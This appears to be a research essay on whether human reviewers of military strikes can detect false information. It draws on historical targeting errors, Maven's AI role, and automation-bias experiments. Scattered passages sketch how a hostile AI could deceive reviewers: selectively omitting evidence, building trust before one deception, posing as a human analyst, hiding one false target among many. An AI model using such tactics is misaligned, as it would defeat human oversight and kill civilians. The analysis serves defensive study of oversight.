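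To find out whether two sources are independent, a reviewer would have to trace each back to the person or sensor it came from. If both pass through a computer the adversary controls, they count as one source. Few reviewers can do this during a strike, so somebody has to do it when the system is designed.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of people trusting displays that an adversary had altered. The malware targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges separated uranium isotopes. It interfered with the centrifuges' speed and damaged them over time. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes the operators' screens as showing a stable process while this happened.

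The deception lasted a long time. According to the security company Symantec, the version of Stuxnet that changed the centrifuges' speeds dates from June 2009, and an earlier version had been circulating since 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, and tentatively blamed Stuxnet. Exactly how many Stuxnet broke is uncertain, partly because centrifuges of that model often broke on their own.

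No one discovered the attack from the screens. In early 2010 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who had their own cameras at the plant, noticed that staff were removing unusual numbers of centrifuges but didn't know why. In June a small security firm in Belarus found the malware while investigating why a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting. Researchers didn't work out until November that the malware interfered with motors of the kind that drive centrifuges.

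Broken machines gave the staff at Natanz independent evidence all along that something was wrong with the plant. The staff had much less reason to suspect the readings, since bad parts or faulty assembly would have explained the breakages just as well. A drone crew that received a report contradicting its video might similarly blame a confused soldier or an old map before doubting the video.

The broken centrifuges at Natanz also accumulated over months. A weapons crew has only minutes or hours to decide, and comparable physical evidence that its information was false would appear only after the missile had hit.

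A false view of a street is harder to sustain than a false reading from a motor, because the crew moves the camera, zooms in, switches to infrared and watches people come and go, and the picture has to respond correctly each time. The crew's advantage may be shrinking, because software that generates video has improved a great deal. A hostile AI might also not need to fake the street. It could alter a map label, a set of coordinates or an entry in a target file, which are small, fixed pieces of data much more like the readings at Natanz, and this can change what a genuine picture seems to mean.

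### Strikes approved on wrong information

Armed forces have attacked the wrong people because of errors in labels, coordinates and files, without any adversary tampering with the data. These cases serve as natural experiments in whether reviewers notice false information under real conditions. In one case in the table, the USS Vincennes, the information on the display was correct.

| Engagement | What was wrong | Who reviewed it | Contrary evidence | Deaths |
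| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Crew took a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter | Crew of the ship's combat centre and its captain | The ship's own display; a nearby frigate's assessment | 290 |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Civilian travellers taken for insurgents | Predator crew, video analysts, ground force commander, helicopter crews | Analysts' reports of children | 15 to 23, by different counts |
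| Kunduz, 2015 | Hospital taken for a building held by the Taliban | Crew of a crewed gunship, controller, ground force commander | The original coordinates; the no-strike list | At least 42 |
| Kabul, 2021 | Aid worker's car taken for a car bomb | Drone crew, analysts and commanders of a strike cell | A child visible on the video two minutes before launch | 10 |
| Minab, 2026 | School listed as part of a naval base | Intelligence and targeting staff; a senior officer | An analyst's note, warnings in the database, public satellite images | 157 to 182, by different counts |

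On the morning of 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada spent several hours following three vehicles in Uruzgan, a province of southern Afghanistan. American special forces were operating in a village some miles away, and their commander, who couldn't see the convoy, feared that it was coming to attack them. Analysts in Florida were watching the same video as the crew and reported by text chat that they could see children. The crew disputed this, and by the time the information reached the commander, the children were described as adolescents, who could pass for fighters.

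Two helicopters then attacked the convoy. Their crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and suspected that the group included women. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, put much of the blame on the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, and criticised command posts for failing to analyse the information they had.

Nobody had altered the video from Uruzgan, and some of the people watching it interpreted it correctly, but their interpretation was weakened as it was passed to the commander. An adversary could have exploited this by leaving the evidence in place and relying on the crew to explain it away. The helicopter crews, however, changed their minds within moments of seeing the people from closer range, which supports the idea that seeing people directly is a better check than having another person watch the same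 video.

In Kunduz, the gunship's crew also had a correct source available. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, summarised the investigation in November 2015. He said the coordinates had led to an open field when the aircraft was far out, but correctly led to the intended building once the aircraft returned to its original orbit. By then the crew had settled on the hospital and stopped relying on the coordinates. An electronics failure had cut off the aircraft's video to headquarters, and the ground force commander couldn't see either building.

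Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the hospital's location beforehand, and its staff telephoned about ten minutes after the firing started. The call was the best kind of independent information, an accurate report from people inside the building, but the military had no quick way to act on it. Its headquarters took about another fifteen minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

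The Kabul strike came on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence suggested that the next attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Several drones followed one such car for about eight hours, while analysts mistook ordinary stops and the loading of containers for attack preparations. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

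Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found mistakes in its execution, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but cautioned that the child was easy to miss for someone not looking for one. He recommended that a separate team challenge the strike cell's assumptions as the cell worked.

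The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks. It acknowledged the mistake only after journalists had interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his office that showed him filling the containers with water. The reviewers had hours of surveillance, but nearly all of it was overhead video that they interpreted through the same warning about a white Corolla. The Modern War Institute essay on lethal decisions describes the general problem using a white van. If intelligence links a threat to a white van, any particular white van is weak evidence, and the operator has to rely on context. Someone who could plant the initial warning might be able to mislead reviewers without altering the video.

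### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American forces relying on outdated intelligence hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, with a Tomahawk cruise missile. A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that planners have chosen in advance, so the approval depended on a target file, and nobody was steering by live video as a Reaper crew would. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

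The file described the school building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, which it had once been. Air Force Times reported that the school was less than 100 yards from the base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

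An American analyst noticed these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that didn't connect to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) ("Pentagon investigators: a series of American errors led to the attack on an Iranian primary school"), a Chinese summary of American press reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times. Senator Tim Kaine complained to the Secretary of Defense in July 2026 that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine (2026)). If revalidation meant rereading the main database, it could have gone on for decades without catching the error.

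The people who approved the strike could not see the note, but they did have a warning. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that critical databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish outlet relaying an earlier CNN report, adds that the warnings were automatic and that a senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list.

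On this account, the safeguard of human approval was in place, and someone gave the approval. The officer presumably didn't know that the building was a school, since the warning was about the age of the intelligence. If many Iranian targets carried the same warning, it would have been easy to disregard, like the alarm in GAO's tests that was always red, because even if accurate it gave the officer no reason to treat this target differently from the others.

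No official account has settled these points. Cohen reports that an independent investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, then kept it. The deeper intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike had not begun by early July, and one official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026), and it appears to remain unpublished. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame another office.

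Minab is evidence against the view that reviewers will notice when something is wrong, but it also complicates the argument that independent information would fix the problem. The military already had two pieces of contrary evidence, the analyst's note and the warnings, and could have found a third on a public website. Linking the two databases might have saved the school. So might a rule against approving targets with expired files, if commanders in a hurry could not waive it.

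### A correct display, misread

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles and destroyed the airliner.

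Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared what the crew said with the data the ship had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily along a commercial route and transmitted a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. The crew had received warnings of possible Iranian attacks around the American holiday on 4 July, so they expected a fighter.

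Someone in the combat centre said aloud that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft on his own ship's equipment and judged that it wasn't a threat. Neither view changed the outcome. The equipment's design may have contributed, because the large display didn't show altitude and operators had to track its changes on a smaller one.

The Vincennes case shows that a truthful display can fail to correct a crew that already believes it knows what it is seeing. That crew had only a few minutes and was in a gunfight, so it is a poor comparison for a Reaper crew whose aircraft has been circling for hours. But the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul had hours, and they also interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected. Extra time probably helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence that the target is the wrong one.

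### Errors that reviewers caught

A list of disasters makes reviewers look worse than they are, because it leaves out the errors they caught. When an analyst notices that a military compound has become a school and takes it off a target list, there is no inquiry, and the public rarely hears of it. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. Reviewers may have rejected many others. Nobody can calculate how often reviewers catch false targets without knowing how many they were shown.

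Israel's armed forces have several times released recordings in which an aircrew calls off a strike after noticing children or other civilians. The military chose which recordings to release, so they can't show how common this is, but they do show that crews will stop when they see a reason to. In each recording, however, the crew had an accurate view, and an adversary would want to remove from that view the civilians whose presence made the crew stop.

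A case involving AI is closer to the problem of false information. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that a language model mistook the Arabic for "payment" for a reference to a "payload", which led to people being put on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake. In February 2025, the Associated Press had described what seems to be the same kind of error, or the same incident. In its account, the person verifying the translation initially missed the mistake, and the Israeli intelligence officer who described it caught it only because he happened to be there.

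That is a success for human review, although a fairly alarming one. The officer who caught the error presumably knew Arabic and could compare the machine's output with the original words, which a reviewer given only the finished list could not have done.

Noticing an error may also not be enough to stop a strike. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had located a Yugoslav military supply office at the wrong address, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at its old site. George Tenet, the agency's director, later told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it before the attack. The officer lacked the authority or the right contact to do more.

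Military records may also miss errors in the other direction. New York Times reporters who visited the sites of American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan found that mistaken identity had caused civilian deaths more often than the military's assessments indicated. Investigators who rely on the same video as the strike crew can easily repeat the crew's mistake.

These were accidents, so nobody was trying to hide contrary evidence such as the analyst's note or the child on the video. A hostile AI could look for such evidence and keep it from the reviewer. It could also choose a lie that fit what the reviewer already expected, which an accidental error does only by chance.

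On the other hand, a hostile AI would have to keep its story consistent with whatever reviewers might check, including systems it hadn't reached, whereas an outdated record needs no upkeep. One failure could lead investigators to the AI. On balance, the accidents probably overstate how well reviewers would do against a capable deceiver, at least where it controls most of their sources. They are weaker evidence about reviewers who have a telephone, a second aircraft and half an hour to check what they are shown.

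### When an AI system writes the summary

Most reviewers in these cases worked from material that people had selected for them. AI now does some of that selection. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Maven Smart System developed from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to give its forces AI tools. According to Air Force Times, the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude model, which is built into the system, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

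Accounts differ on how directly Claude generates targets. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day of the war in Iran. According to The New York Times (2026), it doesn't directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. Either way, the reviewer may be looking at a machine's description of the evidence.

A hostile AI that wrote those descriptions could mislead an officer without altering any display or writing a false sentence. If it mentioned the building's history as a naval facility and left out the analyst's note, a conscientious officer would have little reason to hesitate. An audit after the strike might find only an incomplete summary, which an honest error could also produce.

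This position would also weaken checks that used to be separate. If one system has prepared the estimate of civilian harm, the legal argument and the ranking, then the targeteer, the lawyer and the commander all start from the same account of the facts. Combining many sensors in one interface lets an analyst compare them quickly, but it also means that independent sources all pass through one system before reaching the reviewer.

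AI's role in the Minab strike remains unclear. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people, pointing to old data that people had entered. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, from May, called AI's role unclear but reported a preliminary finding that the school was on an AI-generated target list. According to a later account in 凤凰网, investigators named excessive reliance on AI as one of the causes. These accounts can all be partly true, with some people letting a record go out of date and others trusting software to catch the error.

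According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, reviewers were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide, and they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was sound. A hostile AI in Maven's position would receive the same trust without having to state anything false.

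Older figures suggest that the trust was not based on accuracy. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts correctly identified 84%. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. The software has changed a great deal since then, and recognising a vehicle in a photograph is a different task from summarising a file. More accurate software would also give reviewers less reason to look closely. A hostile AI could exploit this by being accurate until the one occasion when it wanted to deceive them.

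Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war in Iran, as saying that the AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true, but a person who makes the final decision in seconds has no time to open the original image. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one every minute and a half on average. Planners had chosen many of them well beforehand, so in principle reviewers had longer than that. But in February 2026 the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

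This was one of the subjects of a hearing on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but doesn't write legislation. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists AI systems that support decisions and the erosion of "meaningful human control" among the concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

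Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. This is close to the position that approval is a weak barrier, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The notice covers misuse and unintended consequences, but not an AI that works against its own operators. Still, if people struggle to check a system that is trying to help them, they are unlikely to do better with a hostile one.

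The Modern War Institute essay proposes that people watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of its targets, instead of relying on last-minute overrides. That should work reasonably well against a faulty sensor or a badly trained model, which tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. It would be much weaker against a hostile AI that placed one false target among a thousand sound ones, because the pattern would hardly change.

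AI could also help the reviewer. Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the strike on the school and that AI spreads such errors faster than before, but also that the military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm. A program could have compared every target's file with recent satellite images, and it would very likely have detected a playground beside a supposed naval building. To protect against a hostile AI, the program would have to run on a separate system, get its images from a separate source and send its findings straight to the officer who approves the strike, because Maven's summary could leave them out.

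## How often people overrule a machine's recommendation

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output unchecked, makes a reviewer with good independent information less likely to act on it when the software recommends something else. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors this bias can cause. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when an officer approves a strike on a school because the software ranked it highly. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer doesn't ask how old a target file is because the software raised no flag.

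People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. This tendency would protect people from a hostile AI's false recommendations, but a crew that distrusted all software would also ignore a program's accurate warning that the target was a school.

### Simulated drone strikes

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports one experiment with 135 people at a university and another online with 423. Each participant saw eight grey images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered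 again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They changed their decision about firing roughly as often. Their accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second, which is worse than guessing. This happened even though the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

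The robot's appearance made little difference. People still changed their minds 65% of the time when a plain machine displayed its answer only in a text box, so the result may well apply to targeting software with no face or voice.

The task was a memory puzzle, which Holbrook and colleagues say does not resemble real military procedure. Once the symbol had gone, nothing in the image showed whether the target was an enemy, whereas a Reaper crew can zoom in or wait for someone to come out of the building. The experiment is a better model of a reviewer who has no way to check, and it suggests that such a reviewer is easily persuaded. Participants who gave in to the robot had started out 49% confident on average, while those who stuck to their answer had started at 66%. Participants were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so they resisted somewhat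 more when the robot was pushing them towards killing.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or not by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

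People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after the AI made a suggestion, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to overconfidence, since people who know a little about a technology often think they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer more gullible. But the rates include changes after both good and bad advice, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people.

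*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated people who did the same task in the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The main result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

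The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people distrusted the AI more often than they over-trusted it. That conclusion looks weak. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its total for the cadets is 516 rounds. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so they would have received AI advice of any kind in only about 524 rounds. The 45% therefore probably includes many rounds in which the cadet was right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to reject. For the same reason, the 8% and 18% may understate how often people gave in when the AI contradicted them.

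The lower rate among cadets is still encouraging, although people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets got 77% of the practice tasks right, against 52% for the public, and took the survey three years later. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for every difference between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but a hostile AI inside a certified targeting system would benefit from the system's good record.

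### Serving personnel and trained operators

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiments that most closely resemble a real strike. According to its abstract, as given in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

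Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

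This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. It also fits Kahn and colleagues' account of Lavender, the best-known example on the other side. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

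But the Israeli experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an officer, and people can trust a machine less than an officer and still trust it too much. As Shereshevsky describes them, the experiments don't show how often participants would have caught a false recommendation from either source. The effect of extra detail is also worrying, because a hostile AI could supply as much convincing detail as a reviewer wanted. It might also avoid the aversion to machines by presenting its output as a human analyst's report.

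Surveys of American officers also find reservations about AI. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members question the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These surveys measure attitudes, and an officer who says AI needs careful oversight may behave differently when tired and reviewing dozens of targets.

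In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on screen. In simple scenes, where participants trusted what they saw themselves, the labels had no significant effect on their decisions.

Radiologists did much worse, although they were experts looking at genuine images. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only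 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hostile AI could build trust over many more than ten cases.

Tiredness may add to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that tired participants in an underwater threat detection study became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve participants' detection, even when they were alert.

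| Participants | What resembles a strike | What does not | Could they check the advice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students and online volunteers | A choice to fire, with civilians at risk | Memory puzzle; no military training | No |
| West Point cadets | Future officers; time pressure | Online survey; no decision to fire | Yes, against a guide |
| Israeli military personnel | Military staff, a replica of a real system, strike approvals | No real deaths; the comparison is between sources | Partly, when they received more detail |
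| Participants in the Australian study | A choice to shoot or hold fire | Simple scenes | Yes, by eye |
| Radiologists | Experts interpreting ambiguous images | Medicine; a simulated AI product | Yes, but only by difficult judgement |

People mostly overruled a wrong machine when they could see for themselves that it was wrong, and mostly gave in when they were unsure, so the results conflict less than they first seem to. Judging whether a compound is a command post or a family business is more like reading a mammogram than like identifying an aircraft with a guide beside it. An experiment to settle the matter would give working targeting staff a realistic system that was usually right, include a few false targets, and count how many the staff caught. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but none seems to have been published.

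### What the machine leaves out

These experiments mostly measure errors of commission. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin point out that theirs could not detect omissions, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. Students without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only about 59% of the events it failed to announce, although the instruments showed those events just as clearly.

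*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes targeting software that determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated files, which exposed them to errors of omission. Even a reviewer who is very sceptical of recommendations may make such errors.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air defence systems show how much an organisation can influence trust in its machines. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Each has modes in which a person identifies and engages the target, and one in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

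During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in all, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft.

The Army had encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. A Defense Science Board review found fault with the operating philosophy, displays and software, and critics of the training said it emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably added to the trust. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target and approved the shot.

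Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot crews might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have fired mostly at friendly aircraft.

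The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying radar contacts. Several qualified sailors on an Aegis ship help identify each contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to send aircraft to look at a doubtful contact. It also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

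Yet the Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew misread a display that was correct. The Army's crews made the opposite mistake by believing a machine that was wrong. The Navy's approach would probably do better against a hostile AI because several people examine each contact, but it wouldn't help if the crew had already made up its mind.

Two systems and a handful of accidents are too few to isolate the effect of training. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that such accidents come largely from poor contact between the users and developers of military software. Training crews to be more sceptical would not have corrected the software fault behind one Patriot failure, in which the computer lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without a restart.

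The Patriot shootdowns show that an armed force can train people to defer to machines, often for good reasons. Perry World House notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are. A hostile AI could exploit such training by presenting its target as an urgent threat.

### Persuasion in conversation

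A conversational AI can answer a person's objections, unlike a ranking on a screen. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate political and social questions with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that were not a draw. Without those details, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

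AI can also change firmly held beliefs. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), about 2,200 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. GPT-4 mostly gave them accurate facts, which probably helped.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested deception more directly in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while chatting with a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with the AI and about 8 with the human. All these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what a current system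 could do.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises for three months with an assistant. For 41 of them the assistant was a talking robot, and for the other 21 it was a person. The cadets then used a five-point scale to answer a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, 48% changed their answer. The median moved from 2 to 3, a large effect by the usual convention (r = 0.58). The robot and the human were about equally influential.

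The same advisers then argued for protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. Sixteen of them returned to their original answers. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't separate persuasion from the effect of being asked the same question again. Still, the second shift suggests that opposing advice can quickly undo the effect of earlier advice, if it reaches the person.

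A briefed and suspicious drone crew should be considerably harder to persuade than these people, especially to attack something absurd. Quiz players have little reason to suspect their chat partner, and their wrong answers don't kill anyone. A crew has rules of engagement, a required standard of positive identification, and usually some evidence of its own, and it can decline to discuss the matter. No published experiment seems to measure how much harder a crew would be to persuade.

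Suspicion would help less if the crew didn't know it was talking to an AI. Crews receive some of their information by text chat, where a hostile AI could pose as an intelligence officer. The Israeli results suggest that people would then be more willing to approve the strike. The crew would also face pressures that the quiz players did not, such as fatigue and reports of friendly troops in danger.

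### Remedies

Warning people that the AI can be wrong is the easiest remedy, but by itself it seems weak. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of sample. On that type, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%. Participants with no AI made errors only 4% of the time. In a later phase the warning seemed to help more, with error rates of 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones. Participants in Holbrook's robot study also received a warning.

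Longer training has more support, mainly from the comparison between cadets and the public, but that comparison can't show which part of a cadet's education helped. According to Breaking Defense, the Army introduced measures during the war in Iraq that were meant to put people firmly in control, but the F/A-18 shootdown happened after that. The new measures evidently did not undo years of drills.

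Another proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this worked in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong and suggests the same remedy. But Holbrook's participants had also answered before the robot did, and most of them still changed their minds. Judging first probably helps people who have real evidence to judge from.

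*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of friction, which makes approval slower or more effortful, with about 200 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. As a group, they relied less on wrong suggestions than people who were shown the suggestion with an explanation, but participants liked the added friction less. Officers under pressure to produce targets would presumably dislike it too, and might look for ways around it.

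A minimum decision time would prevent approvals in a few seconds, though people might not use the time well. Holbrook's participants could study the image for as long as they liked, but it contained nothing that would help. A ten-minute wait would protect people only if the reviewer spent it on something other than the AI's summary.

Requiring written reasons has even less direct evidence behind it. Tossell's cadets had to explain their answers after receiving advice, and about half changed their position and gave reasons for the new one. The study had no comparison group that answered without giving reasons, so the requirement may have helped somewhat. If reviewers had to cite evidence from outside the targeting system, they would find it harder to meet the requirement by repeating the machine's argument.

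Other proposals remain largely untested for strikes. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, along with decision logs that others can audit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that repeated approval requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Adding checkpoints could therefore make each one less effective. The same paper recommends rotating reviewers and giving them practice at the underlying task, because people who rely on automation gradually lose the skill they need to correct it.

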